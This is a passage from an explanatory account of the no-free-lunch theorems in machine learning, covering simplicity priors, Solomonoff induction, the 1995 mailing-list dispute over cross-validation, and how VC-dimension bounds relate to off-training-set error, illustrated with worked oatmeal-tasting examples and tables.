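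Another version of the objection measures simplicity by description length. Algorithmic information theory defines the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In 2013 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter used this theory to argue against the sceptical reading of the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert answers that they assume a particular prior, one that favours targets with short programs, and show that some algorithms are better than others under it, which is consistent with his theorems.

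A small language with eight words of three bits each shows what such a prior does. Six of the words are conditions (hot, cold, bright, dull, reeking, odourless), one means "stop", and one means "never tasty". The rule "tasty if hot and bright" takes three words, or nine bits, and a rule with three conditions takes 12. Each additional bit in a rule's shortest description halves its probability. Of the four rules that fit the six bad bowls, "never tasty" is by far the most probable, and each of the last two kinds of bowl has a 98 percent probability of being bad.

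Suppose the eighth word instead means "tasty if hot and bright". "Never tasty" then has to be spelled out as "hot, cold, stop", since nothing is both hot and cold. The new language can express the same rules as the old one, but after the same six bad bowls, the prior based on it gives each of the last two kinds a 98 percent probability of being tasty. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior looks like a preference for simplicity in some language. A preference for simple rules therefore does not determine which prior to use.

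Defenders of description length reply that the choice of programming language changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant, because any general-purpose language can translate any other with a program of fixed length. Over a very long sequence of data, that constant becomes negligible. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that this reassurance is limited, because for any particular sequence one can find two languages that give it complexities as far apart as one likes. Eight bowls of oatmeal are far too few data to make up for a bad choice of language.

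Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show the same dependence in neural networks in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. They trained networks on the sine curve between −π and π, where a certain polynomial differs from it by less than 1.1 percent. A network given the raw input had a training error of 0.3 percent and an error of about 156 percent between π and 3π. A network of the same design given the sine and cosine of the input had the same training error and an error of 0.3 percent between π and 3π. But if the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error there would have been nearly 100 percent. The researchers settled which function the network would favor when they chose how to present the input, and a general preference for smoothness would not have settled it because both functions are smooth.

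### Universal induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a simplicity prior that predicts a sequence with every possible computer program at once. Each program's initial weight halves with every additional bit of its length, and programs that predict well gain weight as the data come in. Its appeal is a guarantee that does not depend on which sequence the world produces.

The guarantee concerns log loss, which is higher when a predictor gave less probability to what happened. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the outcome probability 1/2, and two bits if it gave it 1/4. Let w be the initial weight of a program in the mixture. The mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that this program gives it, so its total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If the weight is 1/1024, the difference is at most 10 bits, even over a million predictions.

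Wolpert's theorems are compatible with this because the guarantee is relative. If the sequence is fair coin tosses, no predictor can expect to lose less than one bit per toss, and a guarantee of being within 10 bits of a program that has learned nothing is of little use. Averaged evenly over all sequences, the best policy under log loss is to predict 1/2 every time, and the mixture does slightly worse. But compared with that policy, the mixture loses only a bounded amount if the sequence has no pattern, and it gains more and more if a program with substantial weight can predict the sequence.

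Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) agree with Wolpert that this requires a bias from outside the data, but they offer a different reason for the bias. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data sets and neural networks share a preference for low complexity, and that this explains why one type of model works on so many problems. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the complexity is relative to, and what justifies the preference, since past success cannot. They propose favouring programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command.

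They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival can beat the resulting predictor only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. A program with next year's sports results written into it would do better, but nobody could write it now. On this view, a learner can be sure only that no realistic alternative would do much better, not that it will predict well. This is a more modest claim than saying the world is simple. It also reduces the language problem, because every language the learner knows is part of its information. The bound still limits total loss only up to a constant, so it is of little use for a short problem, and it ignores the computer time the method needs.

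Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's method counts as a universal method. If every candidate predictor is a computer program, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that none of them can learn every sequence that a program could generate. For any such predictor, suppose that each day's oatmeal outcome is one the predictor considered no more likely than the other. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing that outcome, and the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because no program can compute it.

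One can compute better and better approximations, but one can never tell whether the latest is more accurate than the one before. To make a prediction, one has to stop somewhere. If a program decides when to stop, the combination is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains the method's good performance. The method performs well because it gives some weight to every predictor in its class, and many weightings with no obvious connection to short programs would do the same.

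Ebtekar and colleagues regard the method as an ideal limit rather than something to run, and cite preliminary evidence that large neural networks lean towards it. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a network on sequences from randomly generated programs, and it learned to predict new sequences in a way similar to the method. They caution that the training data cannot fully explain this result, because even data from the ideal prior leave the network's behaviour on unseen sequences undetermined. Some of the useful bias must therefore have been in the network before training.

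## The cross-validation dispute, 1995 to 1999

The assumption behind cross-validation mattered most to practitioners. In the abstract of the first 1996 paper, Wolpert used cross-validation and anti-cross-validation as his example of two algorithms that nobody can rank a priori. Many researchers could accept that no bias is best for every target. They found it much harder to accept that, under the theorem's conditions, choosing the candidate that does best on held-out data works no better than choosing the one that does worst, because a held-out test seems to replace assumptions with evidence.

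### Why choosing by a test is one more learning algorithm

Cross-validation with a fixed list of candidates is a learning algorithm, since it takes a training set and returns a guess. Suppose the eater has tried six of the eight kinds of oatmeal, and the candidates are again the majority and anti-majority algorithms, which predict the more common and the less common label. Cross-validation sets one bowl aside, trains both candidates on the other five, checks their predictions for the bowl it set aside, and repeats this for each bowl. It then picks the candidate that made fewer mistakes, trains it on all six bowls, and returns its guess. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the candidate that made more mistakes.

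Both programs make a guess from six labelled bowls and use no other information about the target, so the theorem covers both. The candidates are not trained on the held-out bowls before being tested on them, but those bowls are still training examples for the program as a whole, so off-training-set (OTS) error excludes them.

If all six bowls were bad, the majority algorithm would predict every held-out bowl correctly and the anti-majority algorithm would predict none, so the test would favour the majority algorithm as strongly as possible. Cross-validation would then predict "bad" for both untried kinds, and anti-cross-validation would predict "tasty" for both. Both pairs of predictions are rows in the first oatmeal table, and both average 1/2. The test measures how well each candidate predicts one tried bowl from the other five, which has no bearing on the untried kinds when all targets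 count equally.

In a mailing-list post, *Some more on NFL*, Wolpert (1995) stated the claim in two forms. If the candidates are fixed, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation on average over all targets, as in the example. If the target is fixed, it does no better on average over all sets of candidates, which is the average over hypotheses from the second 1996 paper. He also wrote that cross-validation works quite well in practice, and that he had used it and would do so again.

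### The argument on the Connectionists list

The post went to Connectionists, a mailing list for neural-network researchers, where an argument about the theorems was under way by the middle of November 1995. Wolpert had written that there is no a priori reason to expect real targets to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate them. Barak Pearlmutter objected that this amounts to having no reason to expect any structure in the world, although scientists have had some success by assuming it. Wolpert replied that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor guide to what people can predict. An exact molecule-by-molecule description of a gas would be enormously long, yet physicists predict its behaviour very accurately from quantities such as temperature. He agreed that real problems have structure, and gave the success of cross-validation as his example. He was interested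 in how the candidates must relate to the prior for cross-validation to succeed.

Eric Baum, another subscriber, appealed to the general success of human prediction. Wolpert replied in *Correcting misunderstandings about NFL* (Wolpert, 1995) by treating every problem that Baum and his ancestors had ever faced as one huge training set. If Baum makes great predictions, then the algorithm in his brain has a low cross-validation error on that set. But it will do well on the next problem only if a low cross-validation error leads to a low OTS error, which is the point in dispute. When asked whether cross-validation beats its reverse in more real cases, Wolpert answered "most definitely". The two sides therefore agreed on using cross-validation, but disagreed about whether anyone could justify it without an assumption.

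Michael Perrone of IBM's Watson Research Center posted a summary on December 8. He presented the theorems as results about what follows from making no assumptions about the target function, and he valued them for drawing attention to the assumptions people do make. He asked whether anyone could identify a set of assumptions equivalent to assuming that choosing by cross-validation improves generalization.

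### Hicks's defence

Craig Hicks of the Tokyo Institute of Technology thought that cross-validation required hardly any assumptions. Hicks (1995), in *NFL Summary*, called it "nothing more than the random sampling of prediction ability" and argued that if the test cases come from the same population as future cases, the candidate that does better on them on average is by definition the better one. Hicks accepted that cross-validation may find nothing useful, but held that it "cannot be consistently deceptive".

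Two days later Hicks divided the possibilities into two cases. If the target has no structure, or no candidate is related to it, every way of choosing is equally useless, and cross-validation will reveal this by showing no improvement. If the target has structure and some candidates are positively correlated with it, cross-validation beats anti-cross-validation. Hicks concluded that cross-validation is never worse on average, whatever the distribution of targets.

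Whether this is right depends on the definitions. When Hicks asked what anti-cross-validation was, Perrone described a choice among functions, which are fixed guesses that are not trained further. If the two guesses are "all eight kinds are tasty" and "none is", and we test them on one randomly chosen bowl, cross-validation behaves like the copier in the earlier example and anti-cross-validation like the reverser. The table lists their i.i.d. errors next to the OTS errors from that example.

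| Tasty kinds | Targets | Cross-validation, i.i.d. error | Anti-cross-validation, i.i.d. error | Cross-validation, OTS error | Anti-cross-validation, OTS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 0.219 | 0.781 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.464 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
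| Average | 256 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hicks was right about i.i.d. error, since cross-validation between any two finished guesses is never worse than anti-cross-validation on any target. A test case affects the choice only if exactly one of the guesses is right about it, and in such cases the more accurate guess is right at least as often as the other. In OTS error, however, anti-cross-validation, like the reverser, wins on most targets. Cross-validation's average i.i.d. error is 0.0625 below the chance level of 1/2 only because there is a one-in-eight chance that the next bowl is of the kind already tested.

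This mistake hardly matters for final hypotheses when there are many possible inputs, because anti-cross-validation then wins only by tiny margins. Cross-validation can do better than anti-cross-validation, or almost as well, on every target without contradicting the theorem, because nearly all targets give each label to about half the inputs, and on those targets both methods' hypotheses are wrong about half the time.

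Retraining the winner on all the data matters more, because it allows the turncoat algorithms of Wolpert's second paper as candidates. With them, cross-validation is wrong about every untried kind, even when all kinds are tasty. Hicks had seen this weakness. He did not count it as real cross-validation to choose a complexity setting on held-out data and then fit everything else to the whole set, because this assumes that the setting and the other parameters are independent. Excluding that procedure protects his claim, but it leaves out much of what people call cross-validation.

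### What Wolpert got right and wrong in reply

Wolpert first replied to Hicks on December 12, saying that the theorems prove this common intuition wrong. He added that if his conjecture about head-to-head minimax distinctions was correct, cross-validation would be wrong more often than right. The OTS columns of the table are an example of this.

On December 20 he turned to Hicks's idea that one can at least tell from cross-validation when it is useless. He considered a program that follows cross-validation only when one candidate has a much lower held-out error than the other, and otherwise picks at random. Averaged over all targets, this program does exactly as well as one that always picks at random, so a confident result, such as the one from the six bad bowls, is no better a guide than an unclear one.

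This is correct on the theorem's terms, but Hicks had a point too. If coin tosses decided how each kind tastes, the majority algorithm would predict all six held-out bowls correctly for only one training set in 32. With twenty different kinds, it would get a perfect record about once in half a million times. Anyone who gives some credence to the idea that all kinds taste alike will therefore take a perfect record as strong evidence for it. But the record is not evidence against a target on which the tried kinds are all bad and the untried ones all tasty, since that target fits equally well, so anyone who rejects it is relying on a prior.

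Wolpert also denied Hicks's second case outright, writing that anti-cross-validation wins if the candidates are positively correlated with the target. This is true in one sense. Consider all the functions that agree with the target on more than half of the eight kinds. Whatever the target, there are 93 of them: one with no mistakes, eight with one, 28 with two and 56 with three. If they are tested on one bowl, the 29 that get it wrong can have at most two mistakes among the other seven kinds, and their average OTS error is 0.24. The 64 that get it right can have three, and their average is 0.34. So if two candidates drawn at random from the 93 disagree about the test bowl, the one that failed the test is the better choice on average. Limiting the candidates in this way may be the "very natural restriction" that the abstract of the working paper left undefined.

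Neither unqualified statement about positively correlated candidates is right. The result is an average over pairs, but Wolpert's sentence reads as if it held for every pair. If one candidate is perfect and the other makes three mistakes, the test can only favour the perfect one. The average effect also shrinks as the number of kinds grows, and with 1,000 kinds and one test bowl it is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

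### Lemm on real measurements

Joerg Lemm, a theoretical physicist at the University of Münster, argued on December 13 that practice rarely meets the theorems' conditions. He wrote that the theorems assume the labels of the training inputs carry no information about the labels of other inputs, which makes the tie between algorithms rather trivial. Wolpert said this was wrong because the theorems also hold when averaging only over priors with a lot of structure.

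Lemm was closer to the truth here. An average over priors is itself a prior, so a tie for every possible training set still means that the data are useless under that average, however much structure each separate prior has. Wolpert's better answer was that some of his results hold the target fixed and average over the candidates instead, so Lemm's objection does not apply to them.

Lemm also argued that researchers seldom know an input exactly, and that errors in the input mix the labels of neighbouring inputs. The function they can observe is therefore smoother than the true one, and this smoothness comes from the measuring process, not from anyone's prior belief.

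For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of oatmeal, odourless and reeking, and a separate coin toss decides whether each kind is tasty. The eater misjudges the smell of one bowl in five. The first bowl seemed odourless and was tasty, and the second seems to reek. The probability that both bowls are the same kind, and so taste the same, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they are different kinds, the second bowl is equally likely to be tasty or not. Predicting "tasty" is therefore right with probability 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66, even though all targets are equally likely and the eater has never recorded a reeking bowl before.

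Wolpert answered that, even when the inputs are noisy, the theorem still applies to test inputs that are far from the training inputs relative to the noise. If the eater never mistakes a hot bowl for a cold one, tasting hot bowls teaches nothing about cold ones. He also asked what "smooth" could mean for unordered categories. Both sides were right. The gain in the example comes from the chance that an apparently new case is really an old one, so the learner is again relying on memory, and the gain extends only as far as the measurement errors do.

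Lemm thought that situations without such prior information were very artificial, and asked what use the theorems were if a proper theory had to specify that information anyway. Wolpert replied that he was working on detecting telephone fraud for the company MCI, and that nobody could readily tell him how likely a fraudulent call was to come from area code 617, compared with a legitimate one. In his view, people often have no explicit prior, and that is when they most need to watch the assumptions inside their methods.

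### "You have to pay for lunch"

Huaiyu Zhu of Aston University took Wolpert's side. In *Re: NFL and practice*, Zhu (1995) proposed replacing the "useless" no-free-lunch theorem with an equivalent "You have to pay for lunch" theorem, in which the payment is a particular prior. Zhu was disputing the claim that an algorithm will perform well as long as there is some non-uniform prior. If that were true, the algorithm would also perform well when averaged evenly over all non-uniform priors, which the theorem rules out.

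Lemm remarked that real functions are nearly always somewhat smooth, and Zhu asked on what scale. Averaging evenly over all scales of smoothness, in a certain way, gives a prior with no smoothness, so the useful information is the scale. Zhu compared an algorithm that is good for every prior to a perpetual motion machine. Lemm accepted the comparison up to a point, but observed that a system without energy sources is a good approximation to some real systems, while a world without correlations between the answers to different questions does not approximate anything real.

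Hicks tried to find a gap in Zhu's argument. A function that is never negative can be positive at some points and still integrate to zero, if those points have measure zero. Hicks suggested that an algorithm might likewise beat chance in some cases and never do worse. Zhu replied that such cases would have zero probability in practice, and suspected that the proofs rule them out anyway.

That suspicion was correct. With 256 equally weighted targets, each target has nonzero weight, so a gain on some targets must be offset by a loss on others. In Schaffer's version, which integrates over label probabilities, an algorithm's performance is a polynomial in those probabilities and is therefore continuous. A continuous function that is never negative and integrates to zero is zero everywhere.

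Zhu's restatement goes too far in one respect. An algorithm can do better than chance without anyone specifying a prior if the world suits it, and a user who wants a reason for confidence may need much less than a full prior. The copier does better than chance as long as two different kinds have the same label more often than not. That is still an assumption about the world, as Zhu insisted, but it concerns only one probability rather than one for each of 256 targets.

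In his last post, on December 20, Wolpert begged people to stop arguing and read the papers, and told everybody to listen to Zhu. The list's moderator, Dave Touretzky, inserted a note agreeing that the thread should end, since subscribers were starting to protest. He asked people to continue by private e-mail.

### The mean of a Gaussian

The part of the thread that later reached the journals was an experiment Zhu had posted on December 14. It compared three ways to estimate the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1 from 16 data points. The first used the mean of the points, which is the best choice for this problem, and the second used the largest point, which is a bad one. The third, which Zhu called cross-validation, drew one extra point and chose whichever of the first two estimates was closer to it. Zhu averaged the squared errors over 10,000 samples.

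| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Mean of 16 points | 0.0627 |
| Largest of 16 points | 3.4418 |
| Cross-validation on one extra point | 0.5646 |
| Anti-cross-validation on one extra point | 2.94 |
| Coin toss between the two estimates | 1.75 |

The last two rows follow from Zhu's numbers. On every sample, either cross-validation or anti-cross-validation chooses the mean and the other chooses the maximum, so the sum of their errors equals the sum of the errors of the mean and the maximum.

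Cross-validation has nine times the error of the mean because one extra point is a very weak test. The largest of 16 points lies about 1.8 above the true centre on average, so the extra point is closer to it than to the mean about one time in five. Cross-validation then picks the largest point, which is a much worse estimate than the mean.

Kevin Cherkauer of the University of Wisconsin objected that Zhu had confused "harmful" with "suboptimal". He argued that people use cross-validation when they do not know which candidate is better, so the fair comparison is with anti-cross-validation, which does far worse. Zhu answered that the relevant knowledge was available, because the distribution was known to be Gaussian, which implies that the mean is better. According to Zhu, cross-validation performed miserably because it did not use that knowledge.

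Each of them was right about a different claim. The experiment shows that cross-validation can do harm, if harm means losing to a candidate that the user could have chosen outright. It does not refute Hicks's comparison with anti-cross-validation. It is also not a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it involves no unseen inputs and no average over targets, although Zhu presented it as support for the theorem.

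Zhu tried to make the example less artificial by replacing the maximum with more sensible estimates and enlarging the test set. With the median in place of the maximum, cross-validation needed more than two extra points to be worthwhile. With the 70th percentile, it needed more than 16 extra points, which is more data than the estimates used.

Suppose the data are either Gaussian or Cauchy, a distribution with such heavy tails that the mean of many points is no more accurate than a single point. The mean is fully efficient for Gaussian data and useless for Cauchy data, while the median is 64 percent efficient for Gaussian data and 81 percent efficient for Cauchy data. Whether choosing between them by cross-validation beats always using the median, or always using the mean, depends on how often the data are Cauchy, even though cross-validation seems an obviously sensible way to choose. This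 example supports Zhu's general point better than the maximum does, because a reasonable person might face that choice.

### Goutte's stricter cross-validation

Zhu and Richard Rohwer published the Gaussian example in the journal *Neural Computation* in 1996, under the title *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*. In a reply there the next year, Goutte considered a broader class of cross-validation methods and found that a stricter form, leave-one-out cross-validation, gives the expected results on simple examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each data point in turn and fits the candidates to the rest.

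This reply relies on a distinction from Zhu's last post. Held-out data can be used to judge estimates, the particular numbers that two methods produced from one sample, or to judge estimators, the methods themselves. Zhu's experiment used a single point to compare two estimates, whereas leave-one-out compares the two estimators by their predictions over 16 different splits of the data.

Leave-one-out prefers the maximum of 16 points to their mean only if the maximum lies within about 0.37 sample standard deviations of the mean. In Gaussian samples the maximum usually lies nearly two standard deviations above the mean, and a sample could meet the condition only if one point lay extremely far below a tight cluster of all the others. Leave-one-out therefore chooses the mean practically every time, without needing the extra point, and its error is that of the mean, about 0.06.

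Goutte's result removes the example but does not affect the theorem. The six-bowl case, in which the majority algorithm had a perfect record but no advantage, used leave-one-out cross-validation throughout. Goutte's reply establishes that cross-validation should be tested fairly before anyone blames it for a bad choice.

### Tests against cross-validation

In *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (1999), Isabelle Rivals and Léon Personnaz, of the engineering school ESPCI in Paris, found Goutte's conclusion too optimistic for a different reason. They compared leave-one-out cross-validation with classical statistical tests for choosing which terms to include in a linear model, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of terms. They reported that cross-validation performed very poorly by comparison, and recommended tests for both linear and non-linear models.

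The smallest linear problem shows how this can happen. Someone has 16 measurements with Gaussian noise and must decide whether the true mean is zero or the model needs a constant term. A t-test divides the sample mean by its standard error and adds the term if the absolute value of the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.13, the test wrongly adds the term 5 percent of the time when the true mean is zero. Leave-one-out is the same test with a threshold of √(31/15), or about 1.44. The table gives the resulting chance of adding the term.

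| True mean | Leave-one-out adds the term | 5 percent test adds the term |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 17% | 5% |
| Half a standard deviation | about 70% | about 46% |

Even with many measurements, leave-one-out adds a useless term about 16 percent of the time, because its threshold falls towards √2 as the number of measurements grows. Someone with many candidate terms, most of them irrelevant, will end up with a model that contains many useless ones.

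But in the second row, where the term is real and modest in size, the 5 percent test misses it more than half the time, while leave-one-out misses it only about 30 percent of the time. Which method predicts better depends on how many of the candidate terms are real and how large their effects are. Like the pruning that Schaffer studied, the threshold is a bias towards small models, so a researcher who sets it at 5 percent is also making an assumption. The recommendation to use tests is good where irrelevant terms are common, but it cannot hold for every problem.

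### The prior that nobody has written down

None of these papers answered the question Perrone asked in 1995. Goutte's examples show cross-validation working for particular candidates and distributions, and Zhu and Rohwer's show one form of it failing. In his 2020 account, Wolpert still wanted a general condition on how the distribution over problems relates to the set of candidates, and knew of nobody who had formalized one.

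A useful assumption for justifying cross-validation would describe the problems and the candidates well enough that someone could check it, or at least argue about it, before seeing the results. For two candidates, cross-validation beats its reverse, which picks the candidate with more held-out mistakes, if the candidate with fewer held-out mistakes also has the lower off-training-set (OTS) error, averaged over the problems that come up and weighted by the size of the difference. Assuming this condition only restates that cross-validation works. Later philosophers have defended cross-validation relative to models that the user supplies, which is a more limited aim than Wolpert's. He wanted the prior that scientists share when they trust held-out tests across every subject they study.

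## The dispute with computational learning theory

Perrone and Wolpert were looking for an assumption that would justify trusting a held-out test. Computational learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs, seemed not to need one. Its best-known theorems hold for every target and every distribution of inputs, and they limit how far a rule's training error can differ from its error on new cases. Yet Wolpert ends his first 1996 paper by denying that a good fit, a simple family of rules and plenty of data together make low off-training-set (OTS) error likely. Both results are proved, so they must be consistent, though it is not obvious how.

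### What the guarantee covers

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the eight rules that look at one oatmeal attribute at most can label three kinds of bowl (one that is only hot, one that is only bright and one that only reeks) in all eight possible ways. They cannot label any four kinds in all 16 possible ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

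The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the central result as a limit on the gap between training error and i.i.d. error that depends on the VC dimension and the number of examples. A standard version runs as follows. Take any family of rules with VC dimension v, any number of examples m, any δ between 0 and 1, and any distribution of labelled inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m training examples, every rule h in the family satisfies

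|i.i.d. error of h − training error of h| ≤ c × √((v + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a fixed constant. The order of these conditions matters. The family comes before the data, and the limit is the same for all distributions. The probability concerns only which training set turns up. And since the limit covers all the rules at once, it covers whichever rule the learner picks.

For a family of k rules, one can calculate the limit without the unknown constant. A single rule's training error and i.i.d. error differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²), whatever the distribution. Adding this up over all k rules and setting the total equal to δ gives a limit of √(ln(2k/δ) / (2m)). If bowls have 40 yes/no attributes instead of three, there are about a trillion kinds of bowl. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ rules that join conditions with "and", because each rule can require an attribute to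 be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. With 100,000 examples, there is a 95 percent chance that every one of these rules has an i.i.d. error within 1.6 percentage points of its training error.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" property and uses it to justify empirical risk minimization, choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes. If training error and i.i.d. error differ by at most ε for every rule in the family, the chosen rule's i.i.d. error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, the one with the lowest i.i.d. error, and the best rule's training error is at most its i.i.d. error plus ε. The chosen rule's i.i.d. error is therefore within 2ε of the best rule's. The argument uses no prior over targets.

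### Before and after the data

"High probability" means different things in Wolpert's claim and in the VC bound. The bound fixes the target and gives the probability of drawing an unrepresentative training set, whereas Wolpert considers someone who already has a particular training set and doesn't know the target.

Suppose a friend proposes the rule "never tasty", and the eater tests it on 20 different kinds drawn at random from a million. If half of the million kinds are tasty, the chance that all 20 are bad is about one in a million, whichever half is tasty. The test would therefore very rarely support this false rule.

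Now suppose that all 20 bowls were bad. The rule's chance of failing on the other kinds depends on what was likely beforehand. The left column of the table gives the prior probability that all kinds are bad. Otherwise, all targets are equally likely.

| Prior probability that all kinds are bad | Probability, after 20 bad bowls, that about half of the other kinds are tasty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
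| 1 in 1 million | 49% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |
| None beyond the equal weighting of all targets | practically 100% |

The same is true of a medical test. Even if it gives a false alarm for only one healthy person in a million, a positive result is probably false when the disease is much rarer than that. Similarly, for each target on which half the kinds are tasty, very few training sets mislead the eater, but the rule fails on nearly all the targets that fit this one training set.

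Sterkenburg gives the same warning from the side of learning theory. A guarantee that holds before sampling does not by itself entail that a rule with low training error probably has low true error. One way to supply the missing step, associated with the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the rule is good or something very rare has happened. Another, from Jerzy Neyman, is to treat trusting rules with low training error as a policy that will seldom mislead. Sterkenburg accepts that guarantees of this kind justify a method.

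In 2020 Wolpert called the learning theorists' probability "backwards", because it conditions on the unknown target. Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about this, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not settle the question. That disagreement does not explain the whole conflict, since one of Wolpert's four averages is taken over training sets of a fixed size as well as over targets, and all algorithms still perform equally well.

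### What memory contributes

Wolpert's other explanation is that learning theorists measure i.i.d. error. How much this matters depends on the number of inputs. The table shows the effect for a learner that memorizes its training set when every label is a fair coin toss.

| Equally likely kinds | Kinds seen | i.i.d. error | OTS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2/8 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 × 1/2 = 0.4995 | 0.5 |
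| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 1,000,000 | 0.4999995 | 0.5 |

With eight kinds of input, the learner achieves an i.i.d. error of 0.125 entirely by recalling its training examples, although the result looks like successful learning. With a million kinds, the i.i.d. and off-training-set errors are almost the same.

The i.i.d. error and the OTS error can also differ widely when there are many kinds of bowl, if some are much more common than others. Suppose that 99 percent of all bowls are of one kind, which is bad, and that the rest are spread over a million other kinds, all tasty. The family contains only the rule "never tasty", so its VC dimension is 0. After 1,000 bowls the training error will be about 1 percent, close to the i.i.d. error, as the bound implies. The OTS error is 100 percent, because all the unseen kinds are tasty. Here Wolpert's claim about VC dimension holds even when the target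 is fixed and the training set has not yet been drawn.

A learner can notice this trap, because about 990 of the 1,000 bowls are repeats. Roos and colleagues turned that observation into a theorem. A training set of n cases cannot cover more probability than the n most common inputs have together. If that probability were large, the training set would probably contain many repeats. Few repeats are therefore good evidence that the training set covers little probability, and so that the i.i.d. and OTS errors are close for every possible guess. Any guarantee about i.i.d. error then also holds for OTS error, with a somewhat wider margin.

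Roos and colleagues computed the margin, at 95 percent confidence, for the 17 data sets mentioned earlier. It was 3.8 percentage points for a set of 4,177 cases with no repeats and 9.6 points for one of 32,562 cases with 25 repeats. For 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repeats it was 65 points, which is too wide to be useful. Eleven of the 17 margins were below 17 points. Even these are wide if the error itself is 5 or 10 percent, but they refute the idea, which Roos and colleagues found in Wolpert's work, that conventional learning theory is "ill-suited" to unseen cases.

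In 2020 Wolpert still held that even if one algorithm has a lower i.i.d. error than another on every target, this doesn't show an advantage in off-training-set (OTS) error, however large the input space. He is right. For example, two learners might make the same predictions for all unseen inputs, while one recalls the labels it has seen and the other reverses them. The first has a lower i.i.d. error on every target, but their OTS errors are identical. With a million inputs and 1,000 seen, however, the first learner's advantage in i.i.d. error is 0.001. When all targets count equally, any learner's average advantage in i.i.d. error comes from the seen inputs, so no learner can beat another by more than 0.001 on every target. The VC bound instead compares the chosen rule with the other rules in its family, and there the advantage can be large.

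### Guarantees in the limit

Some learning algorithms are universally consistent, which means that their error approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, whatever the distribution. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the most common label among the k most similar training cases, is one example if k grows at a suitable rate. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, Von Luxburg and Schölkopf ask how this can be true if no algorithm beats random guessing on average. They answer that consistency concerns unlimited data, while the no-free-lunch theorems concern a finite training set. A learner that has already seen every input only has to recall the labels.

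The memorizing learner illustrates this. If it draws bowls at random from a million kinds with coin-toss labels, its i.i.d. error is 0.4995 after 1,000 draws, about 0.18 after a million, and about 0.003 after five million. Its OTS error stays at 0.5 until it has seen every kind. Consistency means that some amount of data is enough for each distribution, but the textbook no-free-lunch theorem implies that no single amount is enough for all of them. A learner that doesn't know how many kinds there are therefore cannot tell how far it is from the limit.

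The bad distribution in that theorem must be spread over many more inputs than the training set can cover, so knowledge about the inputs can rule it out. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this precise with Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. If the entropy is known to be small, the evenly spread distribution in the usual proof is ruled out. The paper proves another no-free-lunch theorem for this case, with a condition on the size of the training set.

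This explains consistency, but not the VC bound, which applies to finite training sets and needs the same number of examples whatever the distribution.

### Which error to measure

Roos and colleagues criticized the pessimism of the no-free-lunch literature but defended off-training-set (OTS) error as a measure. Dictionaries often define induction and generalization in terms of unseen instances, so OTS error is close to the ordinary meaning of both words. They also rejected the common reply that repeats never happen when inputs are continuous quantities such as weights, because recorded values are often rounded, which can produce repeats.

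The main argument against off-training-set (OTS) error is that inputs seen in training can still pose a learning problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that when labels are partly random, one observation doesn't settle what to predict for that input. If a kind of oatmeal is tasty 70 percent of the time, someone who has tried it once and predicts the same result again will be wrong 42 percent of the time. Someone who has tried it 25 times and predicts the more common result will be wrong about 31 percent of the time, close to the minimum of 30 percent. OTS error doesn't measure this improvement because it excludes inputs seen in training.

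Baxter had complained that the test distribution changes with the training set. Grossman and colleagues, including Wolpert, proved a strange consequence of this: expected OTS error can rise as the training set grows, even for a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. Suppose that nine bowls in ten are of kind A, which the eater knows to be tasty, and one in ten is of kind B, whose label is a coin toss. Before the eater tastes any, the chance of a mistake about the next bowl is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. If the first bowl is of kind A, only B is left, and the chance of a mistake is 50 percent. If the first bowl is of kind B, only A is left, and the eater makes no mistakes. The expected OTS error after one bowl is therefore 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, while the expected i.i.d. error has fallen from 5 to 4.5 percent. OTS error rises because the test has become harder, not because the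 learner has become worse. Grossman and colleagues proved that such a rise is impossible when all inputs are equally likely to be drawn.

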